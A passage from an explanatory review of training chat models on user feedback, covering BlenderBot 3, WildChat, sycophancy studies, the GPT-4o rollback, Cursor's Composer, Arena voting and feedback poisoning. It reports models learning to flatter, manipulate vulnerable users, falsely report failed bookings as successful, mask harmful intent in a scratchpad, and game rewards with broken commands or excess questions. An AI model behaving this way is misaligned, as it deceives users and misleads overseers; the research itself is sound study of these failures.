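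Suppose a user dislikes the reply "The capital of Australia is Sydney". At the last word, the model gives Sydney a score of 3, Canberra 2 and Melbourne 1, and k is 2. The software picks Canberra as the alternative 73% of the time. When it does, the loss is log(1 + e) = 1.31. If we adjust the scores directly with a step size of 1, Sydney drops to 2.27, Canberra rises to 2.73 and the loss falls to 0.49. Further updates get smaller as the gap widens, so training doesn't keep lowering the score of a word that is already unlikely.

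The example also shows two weaknesses. In the other 27% of cases, the software picks Melbourne and the update promotes another wrong answer, so the method works best when the model already gives the right answer a high score. Like OpenClaw-RL's scores, the loss also penalises the words that were fine, here "capital" and "Australia".

Adolphs and colleagues got their best results by repeating the process. After each round of training, the model wrote new replies, a classifier labelled them good or bad, and the researchers added them to the training data. The new examples contain the model's current mistakes, which may differ from its earlier ones.

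### What training on the conversations did

Xu and colleagues compared nine versions of the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. Every version after the second started from the mixture that included the public datasets. The researchers measured how many of each version's replies the reward model rated good and how much their wording overlapped with reference replies from lab members (the F1 score, where higher is better).

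| Training data added | Rated good by the reward model | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All messages written by users | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All replies written by the chatbot | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Chatbot replies with users' own thumbs | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Chatbot replies labelled by a reward model trained only on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
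| Only the replies that the main reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Replies that the main reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The paper's text gives 90.4% for the last row, but this seems to be an error, since 90.4% is the figure for a single round.

Training the chatbot to imitate users' messages made it worse, as expected given crowdworkers' low opinion of those messages. Training it to imitate all of its own earlier replies, good and bad, changed little. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback raised the reward model's rating by 1.8 points but lowered word overlap to the worst score in the table.

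The same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was much more useful once a reward model had learned from it and labelled every reply, which raised the rating to 89.5% without any paid labels. Switching to the main reward model, which had also learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets, added only 0.9 points. The public's feedback was therefore useful, but too sparse and noisy to use directly. Training on bad replies as well, using the Cringe loss, improved word overlap but raised the rating by just 0.1 points.

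The rating is not independent, because the reward model was scoring chatbots trained on its own labels. It also overlooked repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so the researchers had to add rules for these when training the full-size model.

Human judgements of the full-size model are therefore better evidence. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original model's replies good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds of training. These replies came from 213 conversations that Meta had screened for safety. Meta also put the final version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public website, where users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. The live result is stronger evidence because the crowdworkers' labels had shaped the training, but it comes from only 957 conversations. The two groups also differed on nonsensical replies, with crowdworkers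 finding fewer than before and users flagging slightly more.

BlenderBot 3x was better than its predecessor, but it isn't clear how much users' ratings contributed. The reward-model results suggest that a version trained on the same conversations with only the paid labels would have done almost as well. The public's most valuable contribution may have been the conversations. Publicly available dialogue datasets gave no improvement, perhaps because they covered different topics from the ones visitors wanted to talk about.

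More detailed feedback may also improve a chatbot more than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do. In an experiment by Shuster and colleagues, paid participants gave several kinds of feedback on chatbots that search the internet. One of them, SeeKeR, gave good replies 49.3% of the time before training on this feedback. Training on thumbs ratings raised this to between 53.7% and 55.5%, depending on the method. Training on corrections to the step that had gone wrong, such as a badly worded search, raised it to 56.7%, and combining corrections with thumbs ratings raised it to 59.1%. Unlike paid participants, most visitors to a public demo have no reason to find the faulty step.

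### Better conversation, no better safety

People preferred the feedback-tuned model, but it was no safer than the original. Xu and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter versions on conversations at four levels of hostility and used a safety classifier to rate the replies. At the most hostile level, 64.2% of the original model's replies were rated safe, compared with 59.8% after feedback tuning with the reward model's labels. At the three milder levels, the share changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

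The fall may partly be chance, since the researchers give no margin of error. But the tuning clearly didn't help, even though the reward model had been trained on safety datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores reflected many qualities besides safety, and that it labelled some unsafe replies as good.

They then tried several remedies. Training with the Cringe loss on unsafe replies raised safety at the most adversarial level to only 64.8%, and the model often became incoherent because it had learned what to avoid but not what to say instead. Next they trained the model to answer unsafe conversations with a stock reply suggesting a change of subject. Safety rose to 99.4%, but the model also used the stock reply in harmless conversations, and the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell to 39.7%.

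The researchers fixed this by varying the stock reply so that it named the sensitive topic, and by using the Cringe loss to discourage that reply in safe conversations. The resulting model gave safe replies at least 99.6% of the time at every level, and its rating from the reward model returned to 90.4%.

The 99.6% figure calls for some caution because the safety classifier that graded the replies had also selected the unsafe training examples, and it easily recognises a polite change of subject as safe. The model had learned when to change the subject on this website, and the result doesn't show whether it would do so when faced with a new kind of attack.

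### Feedback hidden in chat logs

BlenderBot 3 is an old model whose users could give feedback by pressing buttons. In most newer work, researchers look for feedback in what people type to more capable models. Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat contains conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare models, so it contains more trick questions and fewer everyday tasks than WildChat.

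Estimates of how much feedback such logs contain vary widely. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It classed about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of WildChat's longer conversations.

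Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. Peng and colleagues told their model to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong, while Liu and colleagues counted any request for missing information as feedback. Thirty-four conversations is also a tiny sample. Automatic detection is another part of the problem. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their own labels and found that it caught only 36% of the feedback, and that 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback.

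Praise was particularly misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M, users were trying to get past a model's safeguards and encouraging it to go further. Training on all praised replies would reward the model for answering such requests. It can also reward sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear.

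### Complaints about correct refusals

The opposite mistake is to train on complaints about correct refusals. A user might ask for help with a crime and call the model useless when it declines. In the log, that complaint looks the same as one about a bad answer.

Peng and colleagues measured how much damage such complaints can do. They sorted users' reactions in WildChat into four levels, from rejection (1) to clear satisfaction (4), after dropping the neutral ones. They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user's reaction y to a reply x would be above each level:

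$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

If the model gives a reply a 90% chance of exceeding level 1, 60% of exceeding level 2 and 10% of exceeding level 3, the reply's score is 2.6. Like KTO, this method doesn't need pairs of replies.

Before training, the researchers used another language model to look for complaints about justified refusals. It corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the 186,000 examples. The researchers trained one reward model with these corrections and another without them. On test prompts that a model ought to refuse, the first scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the second.

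The corrections also made the reward model worse on harmless prompts, a result Peng and colleagues don't dwell on. The helpful reply is the right choice on these prompts, and the corrected model chose it 72.0% of the time, against 97.0% without the corrections. A few hundred labels shifted the model from favouring an answer to almost every prompt to favouring refusals too often.

This can be true even though Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common after complaints as after praise. Refusals are so rare in ordinary chats that a reward model is trained on few examples of them, so a few wrong labels can largely determine what it learns about refusals.

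### When implicit feedback improved models

Liu and colleagues first tried the simplest approach, using KTO to train on users' praise and complaints, with mixed results. Vicuna, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same as before on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 after training on WildChat feedback and to 21.3 after training on LMSYS-Chat-1M feedback. Mistral 7B improved on MT-Bench with both sources, but it had started from a much lower score.

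The content of a complaint should be more useful than the fact that a user complained, so the researchers next had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies that users had complained about, and trained Vicuna on the rewrites. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench when GPT-4o-mini was given the complaint and 6.38 when GPT-4o-mini was given only the original request. On WildBench, Vicuna scored lower with the complaint (23.4) than without it (28.0). Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

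Shi and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They had GPT-4 summarise what each user seemed to want, then use that summary to write a better reply. Training on these replies raised the small open-weight model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2. But training on GPT-4's replies to ordinary prompts, without any user feedback, raised it to 32.5%. So about 8 of the 10.6 points came from GPT-4 and only about 2 from the users. For another model, Qwen 2, the version without user feedback did slightly better. Jin and colleagues also found that most of their gain came without the users' comments.

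User feedback appears to contribute more when the test reflects what users asked for. Shi and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3 on requests from people whose chats they had kept out of the training data. The version trained on user feedback won 45.5% of the comparisons and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge could also see a summary of what the users had wanted. Standard benchmarks may miss some of what models learn from feedback, though in this study GPT-4 wrote the training replies and the summaries and also judged the comparisons.

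Training also helped more when it addressed the model's current mistakes. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in two ways. When the reward model scored a fixed set of replies written in advance, Llama's average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When it scored new replies that Llama wrote throughout training, the average rose to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model used in the same way. Meta likewise saw a further gain from a second round of training on its chatbot's new replies.

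However, not all of WildReward's labels come from users. The labelling instructions let the language model settle unclear cases by judging the reply itself, marking good replies as positive and poor ones as rejections. The researchers also counted some neutral messages as positive because they came close to a message of approval on the same topic. Positive examples made up roughly 29% of the dataset, though only 1% of follow-up messages in the first sample were positive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the language model's judgments rather than users' feedback.

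In these studies, feedback worked best when another model filtered or extended it, and when the model being tuned kept producing new replies for scoring. Training on raw approval and disapproval gave small or inconsistent gains.

### People who don't respond

Every method so far learns from people who react, but most people don't. Silence can mean that the answer was fine, that the user gave up, or that they never read it. About 86% of the neutral messages that Peng and colleagues checked by hand were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that produces almost no training signal from such messages. This keeps irrelevant text from distorting the model, but it doesn't reveal what the user thought of the previous reply.

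The people who give feedback are not a random sample of users. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a reply and 900 are happy with it. If 2% of the happy people and 30% of the unhappy ones comment, the log contains 18 compliments and 30 complaints, so most of the feedback is negative even though 90% of users were satisfied. Shi and colleagues warn of this bias in their own data, where users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

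The balance of positive and negative feedback also depends on how a product collects it. BlenderBot 3's buttons drew about as many likes as dislikes, whereas typed complaints in WildChat far outnumbered praise. Few people bother to type a compliment before asking their next question, but clicking a thumbs-up button takes only a second.

Tracking what people look at could capture the preferences of some of the majority who give no feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read replies and tracked their gaze through their webcams. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Ordinary users may be less willing than paid workers to let a chatbot's developer track their gaze, and those who agree would be another unusual group.

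Getting feedback from more people can help with an unrepresentative sample, but collecting more of the same kind of feedback doesn't fix it. Peng and colleagues built pairs of equally sized datasets, with ten times as many users in one as in the other. In each pair, the reward model trained on data from more users did better. However, all of those users had chosen to share their chats in return for free access, and the researchers kept only English and Chinese conversations. BlenderBot 3's data came entirely from adults in the United States who had agreed to share it.

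Researchers can also miss the effects of a biased sample if they test the model on similar people. To build their test set, Shi and colleagues grouped similar requests and kept those where the user's preference was closest to the rest of the group. They wanted to measure what most users like, which is reasonable for a model that everyone shares. But if training made the model worse for people with unusual needs, this test would be unlikely to show it.

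## What does a model learn when user approval is the reward?

A model trained on user approval learns to give replies that people approve of. Most of these are good replies, since people like clear, correct answers. But a user may also press thumbs-up because a reply agrees with them, because its bad consequences haven't appeared yet, or because they can't see everything the model did, and training rewards the model the same way in every case.

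In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not. People who talked to the first version rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Some of them may have been in the right, but the researchers found the same pattern with written disputes in which other people had already judged the user to be wrong.

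Too much flattery can lower approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave people chatbot advice on 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Their ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. When they told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results if approval peaks near the level of flattery in today's commercial models, because Cheng and colleagues compared that level with less flattery and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more. If so, training on average approval would make a blunt model more flattering, but only up to about that level. Sycophantic advice can also be better than none. The ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer and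 brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

People also rate a reply before they see its consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this using conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's closed chatbot, had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another model picked out the conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a theory about being followed or by scripting every message to a partner. These got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average when users had already acted on such advice, and these users often showed signs of regret. It was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so the study can't show how the same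 users would have rated a better reply.

### When flattery wins

Developers usually combine approval with other scores, for example for accuracy or for following a set of written principles. As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a business plan that has a serious flaw. A candid reply that points out the flaw scores 1.0 on principles and 0.4 on approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on principles and 0.7 on approval. If approval carries a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

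$$\text{candid} = 1.0(1-w) + 0.4w = 1 - 0.6w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.1w$$

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.6 + 0.1w is greater than 1 − 0.6w, or when the weight w is above 4/7 (about 57%). At a weight of 50%, the candid reply scores 0.70 and the flattering reply scores 0.65. At 60%, the candid reply scores 0.64 and the flattering reply scores 0.66.

A model can learn to flatter often even when candid replies still score higher. The formula behind DPO weights each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so the lower-scoring reply keeps some of the probability. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give a candid or a flattering reply and β is 0.1. After training, it flatters the user 2% of the time if approval has no weight in the reward, 38% at a weight of 50%, 55% at 60%, and 95% if approval is the only score. A developer could therefore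 add approval to the reward, confirm that candid replies still score higher, and end up with a model that flatters far more often than one trained without it.

Approval can also matter more than its nominal weight suggests. If the two replies both get a principles score of 0.8, approval determines which one scores higher overall, at any weight above zero.

A reward model that combines several aims can avoid reproducing the preference in users' ratings for replies that undermine their own judgement, but still not make such replies less common. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that would undermine the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected replies undermined users' judgement about as often as replies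 picked without the reward model.

Models can also become sycophantic without being rewarded for approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training. After instruction tuning, which comes before preference training, every model's score was already at least 92% of what it was after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest rises came in Olmo 3's final stage of training, which rewards answers that software can check. Its score on a test of how often a model echoes the user's stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

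A project that tunes an open model on public feedback may therefore start with a model that is already sycophantic. But Yang and colleagues studied the preference datasets these developers had chosen, and their result doesn't show what happens when a developer trains repeatedly on little besides users' ratings.

### A model trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did train a model in this way, though with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model that Meta had trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers took the highest- and lowest-rated conversations as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, trained on them with KTO, and started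 the next round with the updated model. They used about 128,000 opening situations, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, in four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to keep drinking or to steal | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To report that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip |
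| Advice on trying something risky, such as gambling | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Its replies varied at random, and KTO increased the likelihood of the variations that the simulated users preferred. Although nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, training the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations, produced similar results more slowly.

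In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is implausible for therapy-style conversations, because many people would object to a chatbot that urged them to drink. The researchers then made most of the simulated users sensible and a minority gullible. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like the memory that some chatbots keep, which gave the model some evidence of the user's type. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It didn't need notes that explicitly labeled a user as gullible, because other differences between the two groups were enough.

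Such a small minority mattered because a model can please everyone only by telling them apart from other users. Encouraging everyone pleases 2% of users and encouraging nobody pleases 98%, so training keeps rewarding any step toward distinguishing the two groups. This also gets around the limit that Conlon and Schwardmann found, because even if most people dislike extreme flattery, a model can save it for those who like it.

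This kind of harm is hard to detect from outside. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model's scores didn't differ at all, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model still learned to encourage harmful wishes in the therapy setting. But it scored better on the public tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

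Their other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users who decide to stay home may never learn that the booking tool was broken, whereas they would discover the lie if they arrived at the airport without a ticket.

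This result matters for open projects because filtering by another model made public feedback useful in the studies of BlenderBot 3 and WildChat. But training still rewards any harmful replies that the filter misses. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, yet the model learned to be consistently harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

When the researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad, it almost always described its harmful advice as good for the user, although they had never trained it on scratchpad text. A developer who checked the scratchpad for bad intent would usually have missed the problem, because the model appeared concerned for the user's well-being.

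### What simulated users can show

Experiments with simulated users can show that training will exploit a weakness if one exists, but not how many real people have that weakness or whether real conversations reveal who they are. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the model in training and the simulated user, so some of the learned behaviour may exploit quirks of that model that people don't share. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because simulated users who tried the risky activity always had a good time.

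The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas real users rate very few. This matters more for a small project than for a large one. If 2% of OpenChatKit's first 1,200 feedback submissions had come from easily led users, that would be about 24 submissions spread across all subjects, probably too few to teach a model to recognise such users. A product with hundreds of millions of users would collect enough in a day.

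Williams and colleagues avoided experimenting on real people because of the cost and because it would be unethical to deploy a model that gets better at harming its users. Later studies have instead tested parts of the result. The ratings of Claude conversations show that real users give extra approval to some replies that could harm them, but they don't show a model learning from that approval.

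Many ordinary models can already turn a user's personal disclosure into a sales argument. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues gave customer-service assistants a hidden sales goal, such as persuading an airline passenger to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Of 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or money troubles as a reason to accept the worse option. Among the nine open-weight models, arguments of this kind rose by 10.4 percentage points more when the customer had said that money was very tight than when they had said it wasn't an issue. The models didn't exploit every weakness, and they used a customer's lack of knowledge less often than a customer's claim to be well informed. One recent closed model, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost never pursued the hidden goal. These assistants were following an instruction, so the study doesn't show that training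 on approval would produce the same behaviour.

Real people often fail to notice when a model manipulates them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. This raised the odds that people chose the worse option five- to eightfold. People still rated the advisers as helpful, so a thumbs-up button would have recorded these conversations as successes.

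### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a live product comes from a closed model. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of how this happened. The company combined several changes that had each looked promising when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the mechanism in the invented example above, where flattery spreads as the principles score loses weight. But OpenAI gave no results for a version trained without those ratings, and said only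 that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

Memory, which lets ChatGPT recall facts about a user from earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. A later study did find a general effect in other models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how often 14 models went along with a claim they should have challenged. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about 7 percentage points.

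OpenAI's checks before releasing the update gave mostly favourable results. The new version did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small group of users who received it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. They were more likely to come back every day, according to a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

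Accounts differ on how clear the internal warnings were. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, says the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Either way, managers put the approval of many users above the judgement of a few specialists.

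The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. A central host can restore an earlier version for everyone at once because it runs the only copy.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over faults in behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it can still miss harm. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were still satisfied with the conversations that had misled them.

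### Composer's two hacks

Cursor's coding model, Composer, also learns from its users, and much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its five-hour cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and Cursor releases the new version only if it passes a set of tests. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update.

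In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. The first two measures are close to what the training rewarded, so they show that training moved the model towards its target but are weaker evidence that programmers got better software.

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Composer works by issuing commands to tools, for example to open a file. Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid command, since it seemed to contain nothing worth learning. A failed attempt at a hard task therefore lowered the model's score, while a broken command did not, so the model began to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably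 fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

In the other, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so a reply without an edit couldn't lose points for bad code. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward formula. The share of edits that users kept could have risen during that time, since users reject few edits from a model that makes only safe ones.

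All of this concerns Composer 1.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor, which Cursor built from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and trained on simulated coding sessions. That model also developed unwanted habits. At times it left long passages of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor's staff watched for such habits during training and sometimes added rewards to counter them.

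### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people supply the reward. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but people with work to do will notice that it isn't done, so every hack becomes a "bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

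That condition assumes the hard part is already solved, and Cursor's own examples only weakly support the argument. Jackson and colleagues don't say that user complaints revealed either hack. They found the excess of clarifying questions through their own monitoring, which would also have worked in a simulation.

The GPT-4o update is a harder test. Real users tried the new version before its release, and OpenAI counted their behaviour in its favour. The same kind of feedback had helped to produce the problem. Users later helped to expose it, and OpenAI drew on their feedback when it decided to act, but by then the update had gone out to a product with 500 million weekly users.

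Code and personal advice differ in what the user can see before rating. A programmer notices at once when a request produces no edit, but a person whose bad idea is praised gets no such sign and enjoys the praise. In the Claude ratings, approval was likewise low where users had reason for regret and high where they had come to believe something false. Real users can therefore expose faults that they notice before rating, but for faults they miss, adding more users only measures the wrong thing more precisely. Some coding faults also go unnoticed, since a programmer may keep an edit for months before discovering that it contains a security hole.

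### Public votes as a target

Approval can also mislead people who are choosing between models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous replies to their prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to tune for votes.

Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second, but people could not download it. LMArena, which runs the site, later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

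LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it tended to write long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. But formatting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the experimental version fell only to fifth in the site's ranking that adjusts for length and layout. Either the tuning had changed more than the layout, or the adjustment doesn't account for things such as a warm tone. The ranks also exaggerate the difference in quality because, as The Decoder notes, neighbouring models often had very close scores.

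LMArena changed its rules in response, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, advises readers to check that a ranked model is the one they can download. The mismatch also limits safety research. The experimental model showed what tuning for votes did, but outsiders could study it only through its published contests, because the weights they could examine were those of the downloadable model.

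Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since examined what Arena votes reward, using a language model to grade 12,759 comparisons in which the user had made some claim. The more agreeable reply won in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. This 8.6-point gap is small, and part of it is harmless, because a model ought to agree with a user who is right. But the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an unjustified moral claim or misjudged a conflict with someone else. It was also twice as large when the stakes were high as when they were low. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similar preference in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other collections of ratings. People preferred replies that validated their feelings and used less direct language, although the preferred replies were no more likely to accept a user's mistaken framing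 of the problem.

A model tuned on such votes would mostly learn harmless things, but it would also learn to side with users in the disputes where they most need an outside view. Whether it learns this habit depends on who votes and what the site asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the same analysis on Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers collected from people in five countries to study differences in values. The overall gap there was only 1.5 points, and on unjustified moral claims people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

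Replacing the voters with an AI judge doesn't by itself remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed with mistaken claims about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play down those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and when they chose values at random, the results went in both directions.

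## Can a few hostile users corrupt a model that learns from everyone?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then took it offline about 16 hours later because users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Tay's website had promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". But many of the worst posts repeated words that users had told Tay to repeat, and the public doesn't know whether this behaviour was built in or learned.

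Tay is therefore weak evidence about feedback poisoning, which is giving dishonest feedback to change what a model learns. Bad feedback can also come from carelessness, when users click at random or misread a reply, but these mistakes have no consistent direction. Trolls give wrong feedback about almost everything. An attacker with a specific aim, such as making a coding model write insecure programs, may vote honestly on every other subject, which would make them much harder to spot.

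### Screening out trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured the damage that trolls can do and tested ways of filtering them out. Their test, SafetyMix, trains a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages that users have labelled themselves, about ten per user. Half the users label everything correctly, and the other half are simulated trolls. This mix is harsher than what BlenderBot 3 faced, where about 26% of conversations were adversarial. The classifier isn't a chat model, but its job is similar to that of a reward model that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

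The table shows the classifier's error rate on new, correctly labelled messages. For the last column, the researchers removed every bad label, which they could do because they knew who was lying.

| The other half of the users | No screening | Users and examples screened | Every bad label removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are helpful too | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of their labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Write difficult messages and flip 80% of their labels | 29% | 11% | 5% |
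| Label carelessly, often at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Write only subtly unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

To screen the data, Ju and colleagues split it into several parts and checked each part with a classifier trained on the others. If a user's labels disagreed with the classifier too often, they removed all of that user's data. From the remaining users, they removed only the labels that disagreed. Against trolls who flipped their labels, this reduced the error from 31% to 12%. Screening individual examples alone reduced it to 19%, and screening whole users alone reduced it to 23%.

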